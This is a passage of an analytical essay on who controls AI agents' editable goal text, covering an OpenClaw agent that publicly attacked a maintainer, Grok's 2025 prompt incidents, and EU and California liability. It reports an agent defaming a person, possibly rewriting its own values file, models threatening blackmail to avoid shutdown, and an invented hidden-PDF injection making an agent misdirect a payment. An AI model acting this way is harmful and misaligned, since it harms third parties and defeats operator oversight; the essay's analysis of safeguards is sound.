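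The spelling suggests that a person wrote some of the lines. "Your a scientific programming God!" contains a mistake that language models rarely make, and the free speech line contains another, "1st ammendment". The second mistake is more informative because the free speech line is one of two that the operator cannot date. A person probably typed it, either into the file or into a message that the agent copied. The other undated line, "Don't stand down", has no such mistake to indicate who wrote it.

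Shambaugh cites three pieces of evidence for drift: the default file invites the agent to rewrite it, the operator claims to have given little guidance, and many lines read like AI writing. The third is weaker than it looks, because several of those lines closely match the prompt by OpenClaw's developers. An owner who pastes in that prompt is ordering the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md, largely in someone else's words. The file would then appear to have drifted, but the change would not be drift in Shambaugh's sense.

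The file includes an instruction to inform the user of any change to it. Shambaugh treats this as evidence against drift, presumably because the operator would have known about the edits. But this operator had told the agent to reply to people without asking and preferred reading its blog to getting messages, so they could easily have left a notice about an edit unread.

The agent's own account doesn't settle who wrote the file either. In a final post about its configuration, it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The model had no way to find out without a record of who typed the words. The post reproduces most of the operator's version of the file, but the operator controlled both the agent and its blog, so the match doesn't independently confirm that version.

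Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably in between. On his account, the operator put in several lines, the agent added and changed others, and the operator supervised it only loosely.

### What the agent could have picked up on Moltbook

The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The forum opened in late January, so anything the agent read there had at most about two weeks to affect the file before the attack.

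Fortune (2026) contrasts Moltbook with a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots drifted away from English because researchers were still training them. Agents on Moltbook used models with fixed weights, so any lasting effect on MJ Rathbun would have had to be in its saved text, as an edit to SOUL.md or a note in memory.

An agent can adopt a value from another agent's posts, but this doesn't seem common. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) describes one such case and treats it as rare. Nobody has pointed to a Moltbook post that resembles "Don't stand down". Such a post, dated before the line entered the personality file, would be the best evidence yet for drift.

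Even then, we might not know who wrote the post. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz gained the ability to pose as any agent on Moltbook and to edit any existing post. Anyone with similar skills could have done the same. A line that MJ Rathbun picked up there could have come from another agent, a person posing as one, or an intruder who had edited someone else's post.

### Several models with the same files

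The Decoder, in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, reports that the operator switched between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each provider received only the requests sent to its own model. The provider whose model wrote the attack could have seen SOUL.md, the rejected contribution and the draft, because the scaffold would have had to send them. It couldn't have seen what the agent did on another company's model the day before, or whether that model had written "Don't stand down". If the operator also ran a model on their own machine, no company would have received the requests sent to it.

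The arrangement looks like good evidence that the agent's aims were in the text. When the operator changed the weights, the agent apparently kept fixing code and writing its blog under the same name. Whatever carried the project from one model to the next had to be in the files, reminders and records on GitHub.

We can't draw the same conclusion about the hostility. Nobody has said publicly which model wrote the attack, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry lists the underlying model as unidentified. Perhaps only one of the models would have written a personal attack when given that file, and the others would have let the matter go. In the table for the purchasing agent and its two files, this would be a single choice in a cell we can't identify.

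The incident also fits the rival reading, that the goal is a trained disposition to follow the text. In a discussion of *AI identity is not tied to its model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that models in settings like Moltbook go along with whatever they think the user wants because training has given them that drive. On this view, MJ Rathbun's models would all have had the same underlying aim of playing whatever character they were given, and SOUL.md specified the character.

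We also don't know whether the agent had a goal of fighting back. It used several means, including research, a blog post, a comment and a second post, which is more than a fixed response to a cue. But this was one dispute, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack. We can't infer much from the apology because we don't know whether it came before or after the operator's message about acting more professionally. The agent may have apologized because it had corrected a false belief about Shambaugh's motives or because it was following a new instruction.

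A single incident is also weak evidence of how likely the file was to cause trouble. Suppose 10,000 agents with files like this one each have a contribution rejected, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of publicly attacking the reviewer. The chance that at least one attacks is about 63%, and we would read only about the agents that did. So the attack could be a typical result of this file or a very rare one.

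The personality file and the GitHub thread are public, so researchers could give both to several models a few hundred times each, with and without the line "Don't stand down", and count the attacks. This would show how much the line affects each model. The test would leave out the agent's saved notes, which may have mattered more.

### What only the logs could settle

Commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post about the case by the security writer Bruce Schneier, Daniel Feenberg objected that we can't know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. He is right that the public record can't prove autonomy, because GitHub's data shows what the account did and when but doesn't include the operator's messages.

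Three kinds of record would resolve most of the open questions. The operator's messages would show whether they ordered or encouraged the attack. A history of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh asked for before the operator came forward, would show when each line appeared and whether the agent wrote it. The requests sent to the models would show which model wrote the post and what was in its input, including anything saved from Moltbook. The providers may still have some of these requests, but the operator's copies were probably lost with the virtual machine.

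Keeping a history of the file would have been easy. OpenClaw advises owners to keep SOUL.md under version control, a standard way for programmers to record every change to a file. The project existed to contribute code through GitHub, which is built around version control.

Whether the owner ordered the attack or SOUL.md drifted matters a good deal for prevention, because a rule that an owner must approve changes to the file might stop a drifting agent but would not stop an owner who wants an attack. Shambaugh thinks the difference matters little, since harassment has become easy and hard to trace in both cases, and this is true for the victims.

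### What each party controlled

The operator had by far the most control. They chose the task, the models and the accounts, and they could read or edit every file and turn the agent off. They could hardly have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular, but the agent was fairly likely to offend somebody eventually, because it had a blog, instructions to push back in its personality file, and standing encouragement to respond however it wanted.

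The operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They took no similar precaution to protect the people it would deal with, such as reading its posts before they went online.

The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on who wrote the file. By their own account, the agent had told them about the negative feedback. They could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent, but they replied with one sentence and let it run for days.

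OpenClaw's developers controlled the default file, the invitation to rewrite it and the software that loads it every session. They knew that such text matters, since OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* tells owners that the file "has real weight". The guide gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, which is close to what the operator eventually told the agent. But it also warns that the tone must suit public replies, and that "sharp is good" while "annoying is not". If this advice was already available in February, the developers had foreseen rude agents and left it to owners to prevent them.

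OpenClaw's authors could also have foreseen unwanted edits. By early February, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* had relayed warnings about combining OpenClaw's persistent memory files with untrusted content. The warnings mainly concerned hostile outsiders, but asking the owner to approve each edit would help against both attackers and drift. The authors had no way to stop this agent, because anyone can run OpenClaw without telling them.

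The companies that developed the models controlled how likely the weights were to produce an attack when given a file like this, and they could set rules for using their services. They could also foresee the general risk. Shambaugh points to Anthropic's tests from the year before, in which models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. But no company had chosen this agent's task or written its file, and we can't assess a particular company's conduct without knowing which model produced the post.

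Moltbook's owners controlled what agents could read there and how well the site protected its posts. The weakness that Nagli found was a serious failure, and the owners could have foreseen that agents would save some of what they read. The owners' share of the blame for this attack is still the most speculative, because it depends on whether a post influenced the agent's file or memory and whether that influence contributed to the attack, and there is no direct evidence for either.

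Unlike the others, GitHub could have suspended the account that the agent used to publish its blog, comments and code. Shambaugh worries that no central body can shut such agents down, which is true of the software on people's computers but not of this account. However, GitHub would have needed someone to report the problem first, and by then the post would already have been public.

### Is the operator alone to blame?

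The case for blaming only the operator is strong. They set the agent loose on strangers who hadn't asked for its help, and everyone else supplied general-purpose tools. If the operator ordered the attack, OpenClaw's default file seems to matter little.

A comment from the agent's account disputed this, arguing that a human subordinate can be corrected or dismissed, whereas an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". But an operator has more control over an agent than most employers have over anyone. An operator can read the agent's instructions, delete any line, take away its accounts or stop it at once. MJ Rathbun's operator eventually deleted the machine it ran on.

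Drift doesn't excuse the operator much either. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, the operator was still at fault for not taking a minute to read a file the agent had been invited to rewrite. The excuse would be stronger if the operator had checked the file regularly and the agent had made the change just before the attack.

But the operator can be fully to blame for leaving the agent unsupervised while OpenClaw's developers are also at fault for letting agents change their own values without approval. It is therefore doubtful that the operator alone is to blame, at least if the agent wasn't simply carrying out an order.

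### Should the models have refused?

Shambaugh says that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write something like this if asked through their websites. If so, the model behind the attack had either weaker training or training that didn't carry over to acting as an agent. The second explanation is quite plausible, given the studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat and then carried them out inside a scaffold.

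The agent may also never have received a request that looked harmful. Reading a programmer's public contributions and blogging about a rejected change are both harmless. Models should be able to help people criticise others by name, including maintainers who treat them unfairly. So the model would have had to notice that its draft made claims about a private person's motives without evidence. It is reasonable to expect this of the model, but it is harder than refusing an order to write a smear.

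Switching between models makes refusals less useful as a safeguard. Suppose an operator rotates equally among four models. After a rejection, three of them would write such an attack 2% of the time and the fourth 50% of the time. If the makers of the first three eliminated the problem, the average rate would fall only from 14% to 12.5%. A scaffold that held back every post naming a person until the operator had read it would work equally well with all four models, unless the operator wanted the attack published.

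## Two changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI trains the Grok models and writes the system prompt for the Grok bot, which replies publicly on the social network X when a user types "@grok" in a post. So xAI controls both the weights and the bot's text, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the agent's text and other companies controlled the weights. Twice in 2025 the bot's posts caused a scandal, and both times xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions.

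### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's prompt. Grok then began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, regardless of what users had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The posts stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

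xAI took more than a day to explain. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. The statement didn't say who that was, how they did it or what words they added. The bot itself posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a model has no special knowledge of who edits its prompt.

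xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch the bot's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The company had already had a warning in February, when users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that called Musk and Donald Trump top spreaders of misinformation. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, Igor Babuschkin of xAI said he wished the employee responsible had asked for confirmation before making the change.

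The May edit looks more like a planted routine than a new goal, since the bot produced much the same material whatever the question. Oddly, an instruction about one political topic also affected answers about baseball. Either the added words were broader than xAI described, or the model applied them too broadly, and only the text of the edit could show which.

### July: eleven old instructions

On 8 July the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted instructions for harming a named man. These are the main events, in Pacific time where the hour is known:

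| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 5 July | Date of the earliest strange posts that users later collected |
| 6 July | xAI publishes a new prompt line about politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update starts adding old instructions to the bot's input |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and starts investigating |
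| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off on X |
| 8 July, night | xAI removes the line published on 6 July |
| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

The 5 July date comes from The Daily Dot, and the history of the published line comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. The rest of the bot's timeline comes from xAI's own statement, which a personal website, *groks instructies*, reproduces in full.

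In that statement, xAI says the root cause was an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which is software that prepares the bot's input before the model receives it. The update was active for 16 hours and added eleven instructions that xAI had retired. Some were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. xAI blamed three of them, which told the bot that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

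According to xAI, these lines led the bot to set aside its core values to make replies engaging, and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. This is closer to a changed goal than anything in the May episode. A bot that aimed to please the people in a thread would adapt its posts to each thread, and would write hateful ones where the thread was hateful. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which this aim doesn't explain.

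### What "independent of the model" leaves open

xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that the change was in the software and not in the weights, which is plausible. It could also mean that the weights didn't matter to the result, which doesn't follow.

xAI found the three lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the input and seeing whether the behaviour stops. The method can show that a line made a difference to this model. As with Otto and Twin Otto, it can't show how much the model contributed, because the model stays the same throughout. xAI also published no figures from its experiments, so nobody outside can tell how often the bot misbehaved with each line or without it.

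According to the statement, no other service using a Grok model was affected. If those services ran the same weights as the bot, that is good evidence that the instructions mattered, but they may have run different ones. Futurism cites a report in The Information in which someone who had worked closely with Grok models said that a new version released on X seemed to lack basic controls that companies usually add after the first stage of training. If so, the bot differed from the other services in its weights as well as its instructions.

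The old instructions became active late on 7 July and the line was published on 6 July, so neither can explain what the bot posted on 5 July. Those early posts may have been strange in a milder way than the later ones. If they were like the later ones, the most likely cause is whatever xAI had changed by 4 July, which could include the weights.

An alternative explanation for the worst posts is the 6 July line, which instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The line was in the published prompt on 8 July while the retired instructions were also active, and xAI removed both, so public evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. xAI's statement doesn't mention the line. Perhaps the ablations ruled it out as a cause, but the company hasn't said so.

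### Would other weights have acted on the same lines?

Willison first blamed the prompt, then added a reply from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the change had that effect on Grok partly because of how xAI trained the model.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, made a similar argument in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in the prompt, and said that relying on a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. But he was discussing the 6 July line, before xAI disclosed the others.

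Direct comparisons are scarce. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that CNN's Hadas Gold tried to get antisemitic remarks from paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and succeeded with Grok after some effort. According to xAI, the retired instructions affected only the bot on X, so the paid version produced such remarks without them.

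The Anti-Defamation League later scored six chatbots on how well they detected antisemitism and other extremism. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026) gives Claude 80 points, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21. The testers used finished products, each with its own company's instructions, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the weights. The test also measured how well chatbots detect hatred, which is a different task from declining to join in.

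The best clue may be that the instructions were old. If xAI had retired them, it had presumably used them before, with an earlier model or a different surrounding prompt. Nobody seems to have reported "MechaHitler" then. If the same lines were fairly harmless at that time, something else must have changed by July. xAI could settle this by saying when it last used the lines and with which weights, or by running them on its older models.

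xAI's next repair also suggests that the weights mattered. Grok 4, which it released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added instructions to rely on independent analysis and to distrust outside accounts of Grok's identity. For the searches, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company was using text to hold back a tendency that it located in the weights.

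### What a test before release would have shown

Testing the model alone would probably have missed the July failure, because the instructions that xAI blames weren't in the model. xAI says that before it connects a new model to the bot, it tests the model alone and then the complete system, including the bot's system prompt and tools, which is close to testing the agent as deployed. This didn't help in July because xAI ran the tests when it introduced a new model, and a software update changed the instructions afterwards. Whoever approved the update may not have regarded it as a change to the bot's behaviour.

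Whether testing found the problem would also have depended on how many hateful threads the test included. Suppose one thread in 1,000 is hateful and the bot joins in with half of those. A test on 300 randomly chosen threads would have only a 14% chance of producing at least one bad reply (1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰), but a bot that answers 100,000 posts a day would produce about 50 bad replies daily. A test on 300 hateful threads would almost certainly reveal the problem. xAI says it tests against the range of users on X, so its tests may have included few hateful threads.

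### Controls on instruction text

Software companies have long used change control, which requires a record and an approval for every change to a running system. The same requirements can apply to a system prompt, and the two Grok episodes test them in different ways.

| Safeguard | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reviews each edit | Already existed, but someone bypassed it | Of little use if the reviewer saw only code |
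| The system refuses unapproved text | Would probably have blocked the edit | Would have worked only on the complete input |
| Tests run again after every change | A few ordinary questions would have revealed it | Hateful threads would probably have revealed it |
| A public log of the live prompt | Would have shown the added words | Would have shown the eleven instructions |
| Rollback to the last good version | Could have ended it once someone noticed | Could have ended it without finding the cause |

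The July column depends on what the company treats as the prompt. A reviewer who reads only the file called "system prompt" will miss instructions that other software adds later. It is safer to review, test and log the complete text that reaches the model. A program could compare that text before and after each update and block any update that adds an unapproved sentence.

xAI's public log had this weakness. As Willison points out, the line about offending politically correct people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, and he recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even a perfect log would only have helped outsiders explain the posts sooner, unless somebody had read the new lines and raised the alarm before the bot used them.

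A rollback might have shortened the July episode considerably. xAI noticed the posts in the morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Restoring the previous day's complete input would have been quicker than working out which of eleven lines caused the posts, and xAI could have run the ablations afterward.

None of these controls stops a bad change that the company wants to make. The 6 July line went into the public log and stayed there until after the scandal.

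### What xAI kept up

On 21 July 2025, sixteen members of Congress asked Musk which of the checks promised in May xAI had introduced, and what tests the company had run before the May and July updates (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). They requested answers by 11 August, but xAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. In its July statement, xAI had said it had already added monitoring systems and "pre-release processes" for the bot, but it didn't describe them.

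xAI has kept its promise to publish prompts better than its other promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the collection included the prompts for Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as the text that xAI inserts ahead of other developers' requests. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed nothing comparable for their leading systems. In July 2026, xAI also released the code of its programming agent, Grok Build, including its system prompts. Willison notes that xAI released the code as a single upload with no history, so readers can't see how the instructions changed.

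A commitment to control changes to the prompts is harder to find. In its risk framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, as high-priority instructions to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users. An unreviewed edit to a prompt can therefore remove a safeguard. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) still lists system prompts but doesn't mention publishing them or reviewing changes to them. It does describe encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring to prevent theft of the weights.

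The 2026 framework also lists events that may lead xAI to re-evaluate a model, including an updated model, a serious incident and a change in how xAI's products use the model that materially increases risk. A prompt edit could count as the last of these, but only if someone at xAI recognised the added risk in advance. xAI said the July 2025 update affected the bot in a way it had not expected.

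## Who is legally responsible for an agent's editable goals

xAI trained Grok's weights and wrote its instructions, so there was little doubt about which company had to answer for the bot. Control over a business's agent usually lies with several parties, as in this invented case.

In January 2027, a furniture maker in Bremen with 40 staff starts using a purchasing agent. It buys the agent from a software company (the framework author), which built the scaffold around a large developer's model. The firm adds a skill for reading PDF files that a freelance programmer sells online. In February an employee, Ines, asks the agent to compare timber prices. A fraudster has broken into a regular supplier's website and added a line to its price list in white letters on a white page. The line is a standing instruction to pay the supplier's invoices into a new account, with a note that finance has approved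 the change and nobody needs to confirm it. The skill extracts the hidden line along with the prices, and the model saves it to memory. Three weeks later the supplier sends a genuine invoice for €48,000, and the agent pays the money into the fraudster's account.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model saves and obeys text in documents | Planted instructions in general, but not this payment |
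| Framework author | What enters memory, whether entries carry their source, when the agent must ask | Planted instructions in any agent that saves what it reads |
| Firm | The choice of agent and skills, the payment limit, checks on new accounts | Invoice fraud, which is much older than AI |
| Employee | Which documents the agent read | Very little, unless the firm had trained her |
| Skill author | Whether hidden text reached the model | Hidden text in PDF files |
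| Fraudster | The instruction and the account | The payment, which was the whole aim |

The agent's goal may not have changed. If it would have stopped on learning whose account it was, it was still trying to pay the supplier but had a false belief about how to do it. The laws below depend on who made, changed or used a system and on what harm followed, not on whether the agent's goal changed.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

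Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. Here the model developer is the provider of the model, and the framework author is the provider of the agent. The firm, not Ines, is the deployer, because she uses the agent under the firm's authority. A firm that assembled its own agent from free software could be both provider and deployer.

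The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and complete a conformity assessment before supplying it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Human oversight and logs would have been useful in the Bremen case, but these duties wouldn't apply there because buying timber isn't on the high-risk list.

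These duties do not yet apply, even to systems on the list. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### When an edit makes someone a provider

Someone other than the original provider can take over the provider's duties. The amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, covers anyone who:

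- puts their own name on a high-risk system,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The planted line did none of these things, but an ordinary edit could. If the firm adds a sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the agent has a high-risk purpose and the firm becomes its provider without changing the weights.

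The framework author would then stop being the provider of that system, but would still have to give the firm technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system, and a sentence in its terms of sale could be enough to specify this.

Substantial modification is harder to apply to memory. The Act defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An instruction saved in a hiring agent's memory never to refer rejected applicants to a person could plausibly qualify, because it could undermine the required human oversight. If a fraudster planted the instruction, a literal reading would make the fraudster the provider and release the company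 that sold the agent from that role, which surely nobody intended. CERRE reports that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that contribute to a system). Those guidelines could rule out the literal reading.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help it needs from them. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, such as a volunteer who publishes a scaffold, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the weights away.

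### Training compute and edited text

Separate rules apply to people who modify the general-purpose model itself. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who significantly modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case judgement about the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

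Editing a prompt or memory uses no training computation. Even if reading the instructions counted, it would add very little. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to read a file of 10,000 tokens. The law firm Freshfields notes that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk. The agent would have to read its file about 1.7 billion times to reach that threshold, which would take over 45,000 years at 100 readings a day.

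An edit that doesn't use the required computation almost certainly can't qualify just because it changed what the model can do. A scaffold can make a model much better at some tasks, but it leaves the model itself unchanged, and the guidelines concern changes to the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is also stricter than the case-by-case wording suggests, since it limits the change of status to modifications above the one-third threshold.

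The high threshold is sensible because providers of models have to do things like document how they trained them, and it would be pointless to ask this of somebody who has only written a paragraph. Even those who cross the threshold have duties only for their own modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. But computation is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Someone could fine-tune a model to obey every document it reads while using far less computation than the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to divide the responsibility in their contracts, since the Act doesn't always make clear who bears it.

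### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act can lead to fines, but it won't get the firm its €48,000 back. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Liability therefore remains a matter for national law, some of which implements EU directives (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The most relevant directive is the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product.

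The firm can't claim under the Directive because only natural persons can, and because a lost payment is pure economic loss, which the Directive excludes. The firm would have to rely on its contracts and on German negligence law.

Suppose the planted line also included an instruction to delete the price list and everything stored with it. Ines had let the agent use a folder on her own laptop, and it deleted her family photographs. Recovering them cost her €900. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for their work, so she may have a claim. If she could have restored the photographs from a free backup, she would have had no financial loss to claim for.

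The framework author is her most obvious defendant, as the agent's manufacturer. If it had given the agent away as open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive wouldn't apply to it. The model developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

The planted line is probably not a product, because the Directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A personality file posted on a forum is probably information too. The same words inside a commercial agent are part of the product and can help make it defective.

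### Control after the sale

Manufacturers often lose control of a product when they sell it, but software makers can keep changing theirs afterwards, so the Directive defines "manufacturer's control" broadly. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, either itself or through a third party. It also has control over a component or modification that it provides, authorises or consents to.

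This control probably doesn't extend to the skill, which the firm in Bremen found on its own, so the framework author probably isn't liable for the skill itself. The framework author would be liable for the skill's defects, alongside the freelance programmer, if it had presented the skill as part of the agent. The Directive gives the similar example of a television whose maker presents it as including another company's video app. But merely making it technically possible to add an item, or recommending a brand, doesn't count as consent.

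The framework author might argue that the agent was safe when it was sold and that the fraudster made it dangerous in February. Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale. Ines can reasonably reply that the defect was the agent's readiness to save orders from strangers, which was there from the start.

Even if the defect arose later, the manufacturer loses the defence when the cause is software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the framework author could have released an update that labelled text from documents as untrusted, its failure to do so would count against it. But if it released the update and the firm never installed it, the missing protection would be beyond the framework author's control.

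The fraudster's crime and the firm's carelessness also do not reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product, because the fraudster and the firm are both third parties in Ines's claim. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, could reduce her compensation.

The Directive also comes close to describing an agent that rewrites its own files. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after sale when deciding whether it is defective, and the Directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The agent's weights did not change, but it would be odd if a manufacturer could avoid this rule by storing what the agent learns as text.

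### Substantial modification without a compute threshold

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

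A text edit can meet both conditions. Suppose a company buys the purchasing agent, rewrites its SOUL.md and sells it as a companion for children. The company has changed the agent's purpose and hazards, so it is now a manufacturer, however little computation it used. It could still escape liability by proving that the harm came from a flaw in a part the edit hadn't affected, such as the payment software.

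The planted line is different because neither the fraudster nor the firm put the agent on the market afterwards, so nobody takes over from the framework author. The line may not be a substantial modification anyway, since a manufacturer who competently assessed the risks of an agent with memory would have foreseen such lines. Relying on what was foreseen gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to foresee less, because more edits then look like someone else's unforeseen modification. A court can limit this incentive by treating the failure to plan for an obvious attack as part of the defect.

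If the firm had bought its agent in 2025, the 1985 directive would apply, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring the agent under the new rules. The new directive's introductory text says that an AI system's continuous learning can modify it, and that the modified product counts as newly supplied at that moment. The courts will have to decide whether a growing memory file counts as continuous learning. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could be a substantial modification under the German law, but saving notes doesn't train the AI.

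### Which countries are ready

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, early November 2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

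That count is out of date for Germany. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the country published its new Act on 27 October. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft law by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Germany has also gone further than the Directive on evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant records, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers, though a third party's refusal doesn't create this presumption. Ines could therefore sue only the framework author and still ask for the model developer's record of the agent's input. That record could show whether the line came from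 the price list or from someone at the firm, unless the developer can protect it as a trade secret.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, limits the defences available to anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they "developed, modified, or used". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

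Suppose the furniture maker is in Fresno, and the supplier sues it over the unpaid invoice and the trouble that followed. The firm used the agent, so it can't defend itself by saying the agent decided to pay someone else. If the firm sues the framework author or the model developer, they can't use that defense either.

The law does not depend on a compute threshold or a list of high-risk uses. Its definition of AI, given in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers a whole machine-based system that infers its outputs from its input, so someone who edits an agent's memory has arguably modified that system. Whether such an edit counts as modification will rarely matter, because most people who edit an agent's files also use the agent.

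But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to show, for example, that the defendant was careless and that this caused the loss. Defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the framework author could point to the fraudster and to the firm's failure to check the new account.

A firm could partly revive the excuse by arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the agent's behavior. Suppose there had been no fraudster, and the agent had written the note about skipping confirmation itself after a harmless clean-up, as the agents in Liang and colleagues' experiment did. Although the firm couldn't plead that the agent acted autonomously, it could argue that no reasonable business would have expected such a note. A court might accept this the first time, but each published experiment and incident makes it less convincing, at least from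 companies that build agents.

Frontier-model statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the developers of the most advanced models, not on the firms that use those models or the people who write their instructions.

### Should responsibility follow control of the text?

The simplest proposal is that whoever controls the text that sets an agent's goals should be legally responsible for what the agent does. They can read and delete a line in a minute, whereas a developer may never see it. This rule also gives firms a reason to look after their files. Matheson similarly advises medical companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act.

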